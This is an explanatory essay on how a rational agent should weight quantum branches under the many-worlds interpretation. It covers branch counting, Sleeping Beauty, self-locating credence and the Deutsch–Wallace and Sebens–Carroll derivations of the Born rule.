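# Choosing when there may be many timelines: how to weight branches, and whether an agent may consider only one

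## What does it mean to consider one timeline or many?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will bring about. It usually assumes that exactly one course of events will happen. But in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own part of a universe that keeps splitting. A timeline, here, is one complete history of events as an observer inside it would record them. If there may be many timelines, an agent needs a way to weight them, and it needs to know whether it may still choose as though there were only one.

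For example, a technician sends a particle into a detector, which can show "up" or "down". Quantum mechanics gives "up" a weight of 0.9 and "down" a weight of 0.1. The agent may accept or decline a bet in which it wins $20 on "up" and loses $100 on "down".

Most people would say that the detector will show one reading, that the agent does not know which, and that "up" is nine times as likely as "down". On Everett's description, the detector will show both readings. Accepting the wager is therefore certain to produce one version of the agent who is $20 richer and another who is $100 poorer, and the two will never meet.

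### Amplitudes, decoherence and branches

The weights come from amplitudes, the complex numbers that quantum mechanics assigns to possible outcomes. By the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. In the bet, the amplitudes are about 0.95 for "up" and 0.32 for "down", so the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

We can't drop the amplitudes and work with probabilities from the start, because amplitudes interfere. The philosopher of physics David Wallace explains this through the two-slit experiment (Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*). Suppose an atom can reach some spot on a screen through the left slit or the right, with amplitudes of size 0.3 and 0.2. To get the probability that it reaches the spot, we add the amplitudes and then square the sum, which gives 0.25 if they have the same sign and 0.01 if they have opposite signs. If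 the atom went through only one slit or the other, we would square each amplitude first and then add, which gives 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. So assuming that the atom took one slit and nobody knows which leads to wrong predictions.

For the detector reading, the same description leads to no noticeably wrong predictions, because of decoherence. A detector is large, and its pointer disturbs the air and scatters light, so the surroundings soon carry many records of its reading. McKeever and Nazir (2026) write out the calculation in *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*. Each interference term is the product of the two amplitudes, which is 0.3 in the bet, multiplied by the overlap between the two states of the surroundings. The overlap is 1 when the surroundings hold no trace of the result, and it drops to nearly 0 once they hold a good record. The interference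 terms drop with it, leaving 0.9 and 0.1, which from then on behave like ordinary probabilities.

Branches are the parts of the quantum state that have stopped noticeably interfering in this way. Wallace compares them to planets. Mars is a world because its parts interact strongly with one another and hardly at all with anything else. A branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude. "Up" will be a group of branches, because other quantum events keep splitting it, and Wallace denies that there is any definite number of branches. But weights add, so the "up" group has a total weight of 0.9 however finely one divides it.

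An agent in a low-weight branch cannot feel that the weight is low. The physicist Lev Vaidman makes this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026). He calls the weight a world's "measure of existence" and says that an observer sees the same brightness however tiny that measure is. Likewise, the version of the agent who has lost $100 feels the full loss, even if that branch has a low weight.

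After decoherence, both readings remain in the total quantum state, and, as McKeever and Nazir stress, nothing in the process picks one as the reading that really happened. In single-history theories only one did, but the theories differ over how. Collapse theories change the equations. In the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber model, each particle jumps to a narrow location about once in 10^16 seconds, or some 300 million years. This hardly matters for one particle, but a detector has so many that one jumps almost at once and settles the reading for all the rest. In pilot-wave theories, the particle had a definite position all along and the quantum wave steered it, so the agent was uncertain only about where it started. The Copenhagen interpretation, a family of views, treats the reading as objectively random and uses collapse as a rule without explaining it.

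The many-worlds interpretation adds nothing to the equations. It treats the agent as another physical system, so the agent also splits when looking at the detector. One part of the state then contains "up" and an agent who sees "up", and the other contains "down" and an agent who sees "down", so neither agent sees a mixture of the two.

Some experiments could, in principle, decide whether there is one timeline or many. Wallace notes that experiments have already ruled out many versions of collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a direct test of many worlds against collapse, but it would require reversing an entire measurement, including the detector, which is far beyond any foreseeable technology. Wallace thinks the case for many worlds is already strong, because the single-history rivals reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics only for slow particles without electromagnetic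 radiation, and most of modern physics lies outside that domain.

Most physicists do not share his confidence. In 2025 the journal *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and received over 1,100 replies. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that 36% favoured Copenhagen, 17% views on which the theory describes only knowledge, 15% many worlds, 7% pilot waves and 4% collapse theories. Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports an open online poll of 1,675 people in which Copenhagen had almost the same share (35.7%) and many worlds had 11%, behind both "no opinion" and "other". The disagreement is old. *Has Anything Changed?* (2025) cites a vote among 48 people at a 1997 workshop,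 where Copenhagen came first with only 27%, and a 2016 poll of 149 physicists, in which it had 39% and Everett's view 6%.

Respondents to the two large polls selected themselves, and the share of physicists who choose an answer is not the probability that it is right. But when the most popular answer gets about a third of the votes and most voters doubt their own answer, an agent has little justification for being certain either way.

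### Four things the agent may not know

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how good a result is for the agent; with sums as small as these, one dollar can count as one unit. The expected utility of an act is what comes out when one multiplies the utility of each possible result by the agent's credence in it and adds up the products. For accepting the bet:

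0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100) = 18 − 10 = +8

Declining is worth 0, so the agent should accept.

One-timeline reasoning, used here, means choosing as if exactly one timeline were real and the agent did not know which. It differs from considering only the likeliest timeline. If the loss were $200 instead of $100, an agent who considered only "up" would still accept, but should decline because the expected utility would be 18 − 20 = −2.

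All-timelines reasoning adds up the values of the outcomes on every branch, each multiplied by the branch's weight. If the weights are the squared amplitudes, the sum is the same as the one above, and the agent again accepts the $100 version. Vaidman recommends this policy, in which people care about each successor in proportion to its measure of existence, and he expects someone who follows it to behave much like a believer in collapse. But the result depends on the weights. If each of the two readings got a weight of one half, the total would be 10 − 50 = −40, and the agent should decline.

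The physicist David Deutsch, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, defines probability through such choices. If an agent doesn't mind whether it gets $10 on only the "up" branches or $9 on all branches, it gives "up" a probability of 0.9. This defines what it means for an agent to assign that probability. Whether a rational agent must assign it is a separate, disputed question.

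Under the number 0.9 there can be four quite different kinds of ignorance.

If only one reading will occur, the agent does not know which outcome it will be. Nearly all of decision theory was developed for this ordinary case.

If both outcomes will occur, an agent who knows the quantum state is, on Vaidman's account, not ignorant of anything before the measurement, but it can become ignorant afterwards of which branch it is on. In Vaidman's example, the agent takes a sleeping pill before the measurement, and while it sleeps, assistants carry it to room A if the reading is "up" and to room B if it is "down". The agent wakes up, keeps its eyes closed, and is asked which room it is in. The question has a true answer that the agent does not know, although it may know everything about the universe as a whole. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Quantum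 Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014), describes it as knowing all there is to know about the universe except where you are in it. This uncertainty does not by itself determine the 0.9, which Vaidman introduces as a separate postulate.

The agent may also not know *how the branches are structured*. Suppose the technician cannot remember whether the device was set to give "up" a weight of 0.9 or of 0.6, and the agent finds the two settings equally credible. Its average weight for "up" is then 0.75, the bet is worth 15 − 25 = −10, and it should decline. The device was set only one way, and the average reflects the agent's uncertainty about which.

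As the surveys suggest, the agent may also not know whether there are branches at all. It then divides its credence among theories of physics, some with many timelines and some with one.

An agent can be in all four conditions at once, and it is easy to mistake one for another, especially "I cannot rule this out" for "this happens on some branch". A bet on pure mathematics shows why this is a mistake. Nobody has computed the digit of pi at decimal place 10^30. The agent has no reason to favour any digit, so its credence that the digit is not a 7 is 0.9. Suppose it is offered the same stakes as in the quantum bet, winning $20 if the digit is not a 7 and losing $100 if it is. The credences and the expected utility of +8 are also the same.

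Accepting the quantum bet has very different results from accepting the pi bet. If many worlds is true, an agent who accepts the quantum bet is certain to win on branches with nine tenths of the weight and lose on branches with the remaining tenth. In the pi bet, the digit is the same on every branch, so either every version of the agent who took the bet wins or every version loses. If the digit is in fact a 4, no timeline in which it is a 7 exists, even with a small weight. A 7 seemed possible only because the agent didn't know the digit.

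Laws of nature are like pi in this respect. Wallace suggests that in a branching universe almost all of our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, are really beliefs about where we are. The many-worlds interpretation is a claim about fundamental physics. If it is true, it is true on every branch, so there are no branches where a collapse theory holds.

An ordinary coin under a cup is a messier case. Small quantum differences can grow until they affect large objects, so there may well be branches where the coin landed heads and others where it landed tails. But the flick of the thumb may have produced the same result in branches that carry nearly all of the weight. The agent's credence of one half describes what the agent knows about the coin and need not match any split among real timelines.

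### Sleeping Beauty

Not knowing where one is can also affect one's beliefs about plain facts. The standard example comes from Elga (2000), *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. She knows the setup. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

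One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake up, so she has learned nothing. The other is 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of all wakings would follow heads.

Elga defends 1/3 in two steps. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she could not tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should find them equally likely. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, since the researchers could toss the coin on Monday night without changing the problem, and a future fair toss is equally likely to land either way. The three possible wakings (heads on Monday, tails on Monday, tails on Tuesday) therefore get equal credence, 1/3 each. Elga accepts the odd consequence that Beauty's credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 although she has received no new information.

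The philosopher David Lewis defended 1/2 in reply, but that answer also has an odd consequence. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Philosophers still disagree about which consequence is easier to accept.

If the coin is a quantum device and many worlds is true, all three wakings happen. When Beauty asks how the coin landed, she is then asking only which waking she is in.

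The rival answers draw on two general principles. Under the self-sampling assumption, as Bostrom first states it in *Anthropic Bias*, an observer should reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers in her reference class, the group she counts as relevantly like herself. Under the self-indication assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from all *possible* observers, so a hypothesis gains credence in proportion to how many observers in her position would exist if it were true.

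Suppose a coin toss creates one observer on heads and two on tails. If the reference class contains nobody else, self-sampling splits the credence evenly between heads and tails, then divides the tails half between the two observers there, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Self-indication gives each of the three possible observers 1/3. With a thousand observers on tails, self-sampling still gives heads 1/2, while self-indication gives it 1/1001. This difference is uncomfortable for an agent who is unsure whether the universe holds one timeline or an enormous number of them.

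This leaves two questions. The first is how an agent should weight timelines when it does not know how many there are or how they are arranged. The weights matter because one set makes the bet worth +8 and another makes it worth −40. The second is whether an agent is justified in considering only one timeline, treating it as real but unknown and the others as ways things might have gone, if those others may be just as real.

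## Can an agent give every timeline the same probability?

The simplest way to weight timelines is to count them and give each one the same probability. If the bet on the particle has one branch for each reading, "up" and "down" each get probability 1/2, and the bet is worth −40. But counting requires a definite number of branches, and in the many-worlds interpretation there may not be one.

Giving every timeline the same probability leads to bad predictions, though the idea is a natural one. Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, asks in what sense one branch could be more probable than another if both are certain to come into existence. Suppose the technician sends in ten particles, one after another, each with a weight of 0.9 for "up". If each of the 1,024 possible sequences of readings is one branch, only 11 branches contain nine or more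 "ups". An agent who counts branches would therefore give nine or more "ups" a probability of about 1%. The Born rule gives 74%, and laboratories find frequencies that agree with the Born rule.

Counting branches predicts the wrong frequencies, but a believer in many worlds needs some other reason to reject it. If counting is the rational way to form expectations in a branching universe, then the frequencies seen in the laboratory are evidence that we don't live in one. Critics use the mismatch as evidence against many worlds. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) lists two obstacles to getting probabilities out of the interpretation: nobody has a mathematically definite way to count branches, and the most natural count doesn't match the Born rule.

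### A universe that is only a tree

In *Three kinds of branching universe*, Wallace (2005) looked for the fault by imagining universes simpler than ours. He never published the paper and keeps it online as an archive, warning readers not to assume he still endorses it. But its argument is easier to follow than the full quantum version, and it shows which features of branching matter.

The simplest universe is a tree of states and nothing else. Each state has one past and may have several futures, and the branches have no weights. An agent in this universe bets for money that it can't spend until later. Wallace asks it to accept two main principles. If two futures are physically identical from some moment before it can spend the money, it shouldn't mind which of them it gets. And if it gets the money on every branch, or on none, it shouldn't mind how many branches there are, which is branching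 indifference. (He also assumes that getting the money on an extra branch is always an improvement, and sets aside as contrived the agents who want varied successors or who ignore branches on which they die.)

Now an atom is about to decay on one branch and stay intact on another. Bet A pays the agent $1,000 if the atom decays, and bet B pays $1,000 if it doesn't. Within a millisecond, the machine that pays out also erases every record of whether the atom decayed and which bet the agent took.

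Whether the agent took bet A or bet B, the universe now contains one branch with an agent who has $1,000 and one with an agent who has nothing. The bets differed only in which branch got the money, and no trace of that remains. So the agent shouldn't care which bet it takes, and an agent who is indifferent between betting on the decay and betting against it gives each outcome a probability of 1/2.

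The erasure only makes the comparison exact. Once the agent has either its money or nothing, it doesn't care whether a record of the atom survives, so its preferences should be the same without the erasure. The same reasoning gives each of N branches a probability of 1/N.

Symmetry alone usually can't justify giving outcomes equal probabilities. The faces of a die are alike, but only one lands on top, so something must have made the difference. In a branching universe, every face lands on top in some branch, so nothing has to break the symmetry.

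Wallace derives a contradiction from this apparent proof of branch counting by comparing two ways of producing three branches.

In one case, a coin toss splits the universe into heads and tails, and a few seconds later a second toss splits only the heads branch in two. The first toss was a two-way split, so heads gets 1/2, and the second toss shouldn't change that. In the other case, a single event splits the universe three ways, into heads-heads, heads-tails and tails. Each branch gets 1/3, so the probability that the first coin is heads is 2/3.

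Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays $60 if the first coin is heads, with the money paid only after all the splitting. It should value the ticket at $30 after two successive tosses and at $40 after the three-way split. But apart from records the agent doesn't care about, both cases lead to the same later state, with $60 in two branches and nothing in the third, so the ticket must have the same value in both.

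Wallace concludes that no way of choosing is rational in a universe like this, because the principles make the agent assign two different values to the same future. He admits in a footnote that he has relied on branching indifference and that an agent might reject it, and he leaves closing this loophole as an exercise for the reader. An agent who cares how many successors it has could avoid the conflict by answering 2/3 in both cases, because two of the three branches end up with heads either way.

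Wallace gives practical reasons for branching indifference. An agent who cared about the number of branches would have to keep track of every radioactive decay around it and work out how much branching each of its acts would cause over the whole future of the universe. Wallace compares this to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body, which a person could say they wanted but could do nothing to bring about. These reasons show that the number of branches is useless as a guide to action, but not that it is unimportant.

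### Adding weights

In Wallace's next universe, each branch has a weight, and when a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one. The erasure argument now forces equal probabilities only on branches of equal weight. Suppose the branch where the atom decays has a weight of 0.9 and the other has a weight of 0.1. After the erasure, the $1,000 is on a branch of weight 0.9 under bet A and on a branch of weight 0.1 under bet B. These futures differ, so the agent is free to prefer one of them.

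That removes the contradiction. If heads and tails on the first toss get 1/2 each, the second toss divides heads' 1/2, perhaps into 1/4 and 1/4, so the three final branches don't have equal weights. If the three final branches get 1/3 each, heads has 2/3 and tails has 1/3. No set of weights makes heads equal to tails and also makes all three final branches equal, so the agent never has to give one future two different probabilities.

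But it is unclear why an agent should care about weights. Wallace imagines a detector with a dial that shows the weight of the branch it is on. An agent who has just lost $100 minds the loss just as much whether the dial reads 0.1 or 0.9. If none of the agent's successors will care about the reading, it seems odd for the agent to care about it when deciding whether to bet.

Wallace considers the argument that an agent shouldn't ignore weights because doing so leads it back into the contradiction. He isn't satisfied with this, and I think most readers would agree. The argument gives the agent a reason to want some set of weights but doesn't explain why these numbers should matter to it.

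### Branches with no finest level

Wallace's own answer is that the quantum state is fundamental in quantum mechanics, and a tree of branches only describes it approximately. An agent can always make the description finer, by giving the pointer's position to another decimal place or by including more of the surroundings. If the agent continues long enough, the pieces begin to interfere noticeably and are no longer branches, but there is no exact point at which this happens, so there is no finest list of branches.

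Wallace concludes that an agent can't sensibly care how many successors it has, because the number changes with the description, so branching indifference is no longer optional. He also concludes that weights belong to events, such as "the detector shows down", which one can always divide further. There is therefore no such thing as "the weight of my branch", and nobody could build the detector with the dial.

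The first conclusion is more convincing than the second. An agent who has lost $100 can't ask what weight its own branch has, but it can ask what weight the event "I lost $100" has, which is 0.1. It can still wonder why its loss was given so little weight when it was deciding.

In the original bet, the probability the agent gets by counting branches depends on how it describes them. At first the agent describes one branch for each reading. Then it notices that when the detector shows "down", the pointer scatters light in one of nine distinguishable ways, and it describes "down" as nine finer branches. Counting branches now gives "down" a probability of 9/10 instead of 1/2. The weight of "down" is still 0.1, divided into nine parts of about 0.011 each. The agent could equally have divided "up" and left "down" as one branch.

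| Description | "Up" branches | "Down" branches | Probability of "down" by counting | Value of bet by counting | Value of bet by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One branch per reading | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −40 | +8 |
| "Down" in nine parts | 1 | 9 | 9/10 | −88 | +8 |
| "Up" in nine parts | 9 | 1 | 1/10 | +8 | +8 |

The particle, the detector and the money are the same in every row. The last row agrees with the Born rule only because of the number of parts chosen.

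Real branching is far messier than this. In *Decoherence and Ontology* (2011), Wallace names three sources of it: deliberate experiments, natural events such as radiation causing a mutation in a cell, and chaotic processes such as the weather, which enlarge tiny differences until they are visible. Chaos is everywhere and doesn't split the world in discrete steps. Wallace says that tomorrow's sunny branches can have a combined weight of 0.7, but that there is no answer to how many there are. He compares the question to asking how many experiences you had yesterday. You had many and could list the main ones, but there is no total.

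In 2026 Wallace put this more strongly. A description with 100 branches may become one with 10,000 at a smaller scale, and he sees no reason to expect even the ratios between kinds of branches to stay roughly the same. He writes that there is "not even an approximate fact of the matter" about how many worlds there are. The ratios matter because counting needs nothing else. If every finer description multiplied the "up" and "down" branches by the same factor, an agent could use their ratio without knowing the total.

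### Counting when the agent looks

The most developed recent defence of counting is by Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*. Khawaja accepts that the naive rule, which counts whatever branches exist at a given time, is inconsistent. After the first coin toss it gives heads 1/2. After the second toss, which happens only on the heads branch, it gives heads 2/3. But the second toss can't turn tails into heads, so by the ordinary rules of probability:

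probability of heads later = (1 × 1/2) + (0 × 1/2) = 1/2

One repair is to divide a branch's probability equally each time it splits. Heads-heads and heads-tails then get 1/4 each, and tails keeps 1/2. This rule is consistent, but it disagrees with the Born rule. In *The Everett Interpretation* (2021), Saunders notes that it would also allow faster-than-light signals.

Khawaja prefers a different repair, Indexed Branch-Counting, under which the agent should count the branches that fit its evidence at the time when it observes the result. If it looks at the first coin straight after the toss, there are two branches, so its credence in heads should be 1/2. If it doesn't look until after the second toss, there are three branches, so its credence in heads should be 2/3, even though the branching is the same in both cases. Khawaja grants that this seems strange, but thinks that's because we are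 used to chances, which don't depend on when anybody looks. Credences about one's own location may well depend on when one looks, as many people think they do in Sleeping Beauty.

For bets, Khawaja suggests counting timelines at the time when the agent receives and uses the payoff. This avoids Wallace's contradiction, because the $60 ticket pays out after all the splitting and so is worth $40 in both cases. But it violates branching indifference, because a later split of the heads branch raises the value of a ticket on heads even though it doesn't change how much money anyone gets.

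Khawaja's main argument for the rule is about accuracy. A common measure of how inaccurate a credence is, the Brier score, takes the distance between the credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) and squares it. Suppose there are n branches and heads occurs on m of them. If the agent's credence in heads is c, then its successors' total inaccuracy is:

m(1 − c)² + (n − m)c²

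This total is lowest when c = m/n, the credence that comes from counting branches. If two of three branches are heads, a credence of 2/3 gives a total of about 0.67, while a credence of 1/2 gives 0.75.

The calculation is correct, but it treats every successor's error as equally important. If we multiply each error by the weight of its branch, the total is lowest when the credence in heads equals the weight of heads. The result therefore depends on the weighting we choose, and the disagreement is about whether successors on low-weight branches matter less.

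Khawaja argues that pain on a low-weight branch hurts just as much, and that a rule that discounts it would require an agent to accept unbearable pain for millions of low-weight successors in return for a benefit to a handful of high-weight ones. This is Wallace's dial again, and it is the strongest argument for counting. But the argument compares numbers of successors, so nobody can state it in those terms if Wallace is right that successors have no definite number.

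The other argument uses exchangeability, the idea that sequences which differ only in order should be equally probable. For example, someone who thinks that all tosses of a coin are alike will give heads-heads-tails the same probability as heads-tails-heads. Khawaja applies this to observers and branches. There are six ways to place three observers on three branches, one on each, and the number of observers who see each result is the same in all six. You are on any given branch in two of the six, so if the six are equally probable, your probability of being on that branch is 1/3.

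This is less persuasive, because exchangeability is reasonable for coin tosses only when one already regards the tosses as alike, and whether branches of unequal weight are alike in the relevant way is the question. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, makes the related point that not knowing which of several distinguishable possibilities is one's own is no reason to spread belief evenly over them. Whatever one divides belief equally over must have a specific physical meaning.

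### Can a vague number still guide the agent?

Khawaja doesn't think vagueness rules out counting. Physicists may have to accept vague chances too. For example, the probabilities in the theory of heat depend on the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. "Very low" has no exact boundary, but physicists still use those probabilities.

An agent could instead hold an imprecise credence, a range in place of a single number. If the acceptable descriptions put the probability of "down" anywhere between 1/2 and 9/10, its credence is that whole range. The bet is then worth between −88 and −40, so the agent can decline it without choosing a description. Khawaja's alternative is to call a statement about vague things true if it is true on every acceptable way of making them precise. No single credence is then correct, but if every acceptable count conflicts with the Born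 rule, it is true that the agent shouldn't in general follow it.

Both replies work as long as the acceptable descriptions are fairly limited. If the agent may also divide "up" into nine parts, the probability of "down" can be anywhere from 1/10 to 9/10 and the bet is worth anything from −88 to +8, so the agent can no longer use the range to decide what to do. With still finer and more lopsided divisions, the range of probabilities approaches 0 to 1 and gives the agent no information.

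Whether the range is narrow is partly a question for physics. Saunders allows in *The Everett Interpretation* that this could be work in progress. If physicists found that the ratios hardly changed between reasonable descriptions, an agent could count branches after all. That result might also discredit many worlds, because the ratios would probably disagree with experiment. Much of the argument against Khawaja therefore depends on Wallace's claim that the ratios aren't stable, which he states without a calculation in the 2026 chapter.

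### Saunders's equal pieces

Saunders keeps the idea of counting and tries to derive the Born rule from it. He divides the quantum state into pieces of equal amplitude, and so equal weight, and counts the pieces. In the bet, if each piece has weight 0.1, nine are "up" and one is "down". If each has weight 0.01, 90 are "up" and 10 are "down". The ratio is 9 to 1 either way, so counting gives "down" a probability of 1/10.

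The pieces may not fit exactly. With pieces of weight 0.03, "up" has 30 and "down" has 3 with a bit left over, a ratio of 10 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Pieces a hundred times smaller give 3,000 and 333, or about 9.01 to 1. The pieces can't be arbitrarily small, because very small ones begin to interfere, but Saunders argues that longer histories allow smaller pieces and that the error disappears in the limit.

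Saunders borrowed the method from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1877 wanted to count the possible microscopic states of a gas. There are infinitely many, so Boltzmann divided the range of possible positions and momenta into cells of equal volume and counted the cells. Changing the size of the cells changed the counts but not the ratios between them. Saunders takes this precedent as evidence that he didn't invent his rule just to get the right answer.

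He also argues against the older way of counting, which includes every branch whose amplitude isn't zero. Suppose the technician reduces the weight of "down" from 0.1 to 0.001 and then to a billionth. "Down" still occurs on as many branches as before, so its probability by counting stays the same. The branches vanish, and the probability drops to zero, only when the weight is exactly zero. No technician can align a real device that exactly, so in practice the count would never depend on how the technician prepared the particle.

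Khawaja replies that a sudden jump needn't be a fault. A tiny change to a state can also reverse whether it has one exact energy, and physicists don't find this troubling. Khawaja also argues that a rule for forming credences doesn't change the equations of quantum mechanics, so it is unclear why the rule must be as smooth as they are.

The second, more serious reply is that decoherence, the loss of interference, already determines what the branches are, if only vaguely. The number of branches that show "up" depends on how many ways the apparatus can register "up", whatever the amplitude is. Saunders's pieces have equal amplitudes, but they don't follow any consistent limit on interference. So Khawaja thinks Saunders must either add a new rule about branches, which makes the theory less simple, or contradict the theory's existing account of branches.

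This seems right as an objection to calling the equal pieces *the* branches. It doesn't affect the ratio of 9 to 1, which anyone can work out from the weights. But then counting the pieces adds little, because an agent has to know the weights before it can cut the state into equal pieces. Saunders grants that the charge of assuming what he wants to prove has some merit. To explain why equal pieces should be equally probable, he turns to a symmetry argument by David Deutsch, part of the attempts to derive the Born rule from rational choice.

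### An unknown number and no number

An agent can cope with not knowing how many timelines there are, as long as there is a definite number. Imagine a machine that makes exact copies of the agent in a universe with no quantum branching. On "up" it leaves one successor, and on "down" it leaves either one or nine. The agent thinks one and nine are equally likely and wants to give every successor the same probability. The probability of "down" is then either 1/2 or 9/10, which averages to 0.7, so a bet that gains 20 on "up" and loses 100 on "down" is worth 6 − 70 = −64. If the agent accepts the self-indication assumption, it first shifts its credence towards nine, because more observers would then exist. This raises the probability of "down" to 5/6. In both cases, the agent's probabilities reflect its uncertainty about a fact, which is how many successors the machine leaves on "down".

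Infinitely many worlds wouldn't necessarily be a problem either. Everett accepted in a 1962 discussion that there were uncountably many. *Everettian mechanics with hyperfinitely many worlds* (2021) offers a way to reconstruct his picture using hyperfinite numbers, which are infinite but obey the arithmetic of finite ones. Khawaja suspects that counting would still work there and would assign infinitesimal probabilities to some claims about where one is.

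But if there is no definite number of branches, averaging is a mistake. "One down branch" and "nine down branches" describe the same state in more or less detail, so they aren't rival hypotheses, and an agent who knew everything about the state would still have no reason to choose between them. The average of 1/2 and 9/10 would depend only on which descriptions the agent happened to think of. Similarly, averaging over the ways to cut an uncut cake can't tell us how many slices it has, although half of the cake is still a definite amount.

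If Wallace is right about branches, an agent in a many-worlds universe can't give every timeline the same probability, because there is no set of timelines to divide the probability among. It can still give probabilities to events it can describe, such as "the detector shows down". Weights are suitable for this because they add up to the same total at every level of detail. But this doesn't show that a rational agent must treat a weight of 0.1 as a probability of 0.1.

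## Why weight timelines by squared amplitude?

An agent can use branch weights as probabilities without contradicting itself, but it still needs a reason to. Two derivations are meant to provide one. In the first, the agent chooses between bets before the measurement, and axioms about rational choice require it to treat a weight of 0.1 as a probability of 0.1. In the second, the agent has already split but hasn't yet looked at the detector, and a principle about belief leads to the same probability.

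### Betting before the measurement

David Deutsch published the first derivation in 1999 and described it as getting a "tends to" from a "does". Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, turned it into a theorem. The agent in the theorem believes in many worlds and knows the quantum state. Its acts are whole physical processes, in which someone prepares a particle, measures it and pays out prizes. The agent has a wide choice of acts. It can give its successors any prize, split a branch into parts of any weights, and erase records that it doesn't care about. Its preferences must satisfy these axioms:

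| Axiom | What it requires | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent can rank its acts, and the ranking never runs in a circle | Links one comparison to the next |
| Diachronic consistency | If its successors on every branch would prefer one way of continuing, the agent prefers it now | Carries the successors' preferences back to the agent |
| Microstate indifference | The agent doesn't care about microscopic differences within a branch | Gives each prize a fixed place in the ranking |
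| Branching indifference | A split that changes nobody's prize is neither good nor bad | Lets successors erase records and split again at no cost |
| State supervenience | Preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts lead to | Makes two bets equally good if they lead to the same state |
| Continuity | A small enough change to two acts doesn't reverse a preference between them | Rules out infinitely good and infinitely bad prizes |

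Suppose "up" and "down" both have amplitude √(1/2). Bet A pays a prize on "up", and bet B pays the same prize on "down". They lead to these states:

A: √(1/2) ("up", prize) + √(1/2) ("down", nothing)

B: √(1/2) ("up", nothing) + √(1/2) ("down", prize)

As in the tree universe, the successors now erase every record of the reading, and both bets then lead to the same state:

√(1/2) (prize) + √(1/2) (nothing)

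State supervenience implies that the agent is indifferent between A followed by erasure and B followed by erasure. The erasure may itself split a branch, so Wallace needs branching indifference to ensure that the agent's successors don't mind it. By diachronic consistency, the agent doesn't mind the erasure either. A and B are therefore equally good without the erasure, and "up" and "down" each have probability 1/2.

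With unequal amplitudes this argument fails, because the erasure leaves a larger amplitude on the prize after one bet than after the other. The proof therefore turns unequal cases into equal ones. Let "up" have weight 2/3 and win the prize, and let "down" have weight 1/3 and win nothing:

√(2/3) ("up", prize) + √(1/3) ("down", nothing)

On the "up" branch, the successor measures a second particle that has two equally weighted outcomes. This doesn't affect the prize, but it multiplies the amplitude of each new part by √(1/2):

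√(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3)

The state now has three parts of equal amplitude:

√(1/3) ("up" 1, prize) + √(1/3) ("up" 2, prize) + √(1/3) ("down", nothing)

By the same argument as before, the agent doesn't mind which of the three parts wins the prize, so each has a probability of 1/3 and "up" has 2/3. Branching indifference means that the second measurement didn't change the value of the bet, so "up" already had a probability of 2/3 before it, which is the square of its original amplitude.

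The square appears because quantum mechanics preserves the total squared amplitude when a branch splits. The "up" branch started with an amplitude of about 0.82, whose square is 2/3, and split into two parts with amplitudes of about 0.58 each. The squares of those amplitudes are 1/3 each and add up to the original 2/3, while the amplitudes themselves add up to more than 0.82.

In the same way, splitting "up" in the running example into Saunders's nine equal pieces gives it a probability of 9/10. A weight that isn't a fraction lies between fractions as close to it as one likes. Since the axioms imply that more weight on the better prize is always preferable, the probability must equal the weight in this case too. Under the full result, the Deutsch–Wallace theorem, an agent that satisfies the axioms ranks acts with any number of prizes by expected utility, using the squared amplitudes as probabilities.

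### Believing after the split

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, ask what the agent should believe when the detector has a reading that the agent hasn't yet seen. There is always such a moment, because an ordinary detector decoheres in less than 10^-20 seconds and a thought takes tens of milliseconds. The agent may not have time to think during that moment, but it can work out before or afterwards what it should believe then.

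The agent can wonder which branch it is on only if there is already a copy of it on each. Its body is still in the same state on both branches, so one could instead say that there is a single agent until news of the reading arrives. Sebens and Carroll prefer to say that everything splits at once, and they accept that events in the Andromeda galaxy are therefore constantly splitting observers on Earth.

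Their main premise is the Epistemic Separability Principle, on which the credence an agent should give to being any one of several observers with identical experiences doesn't depend on the state of their environment. In a measurement, the agent's credence about a detector should therefore depend only on the joint state of the agent and that detector. Suppose "up" and "down" have equal weight, and after an "up" someone else measures a second particle, which splits the "up" branch in two. An agent that counts branches violates the principle, because it lowers its credence in "down" from 1/2 to 1/3 although neither the agent nor its own detector has changed.

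To show that outcomes with equal amplitudes have equal probabilities, Sebens and Carroll add a second display, which the agent hasn't seen either. In the first wiring, it shows a heart after "up" and a diamond after "down". In the second wiring, it shows a diamond after "up" and a heart after "down". By the principle, the credence in "down" is the same under both wirings, because the second display is only part of the first one's environment. The credence in a heart is also the same under both, because the first display is only part of the second one's environment. But the credence in a heart equals the credence in "up" under the first wiring and the credence in "down" under the second, so "up" and "down" are equally probable.

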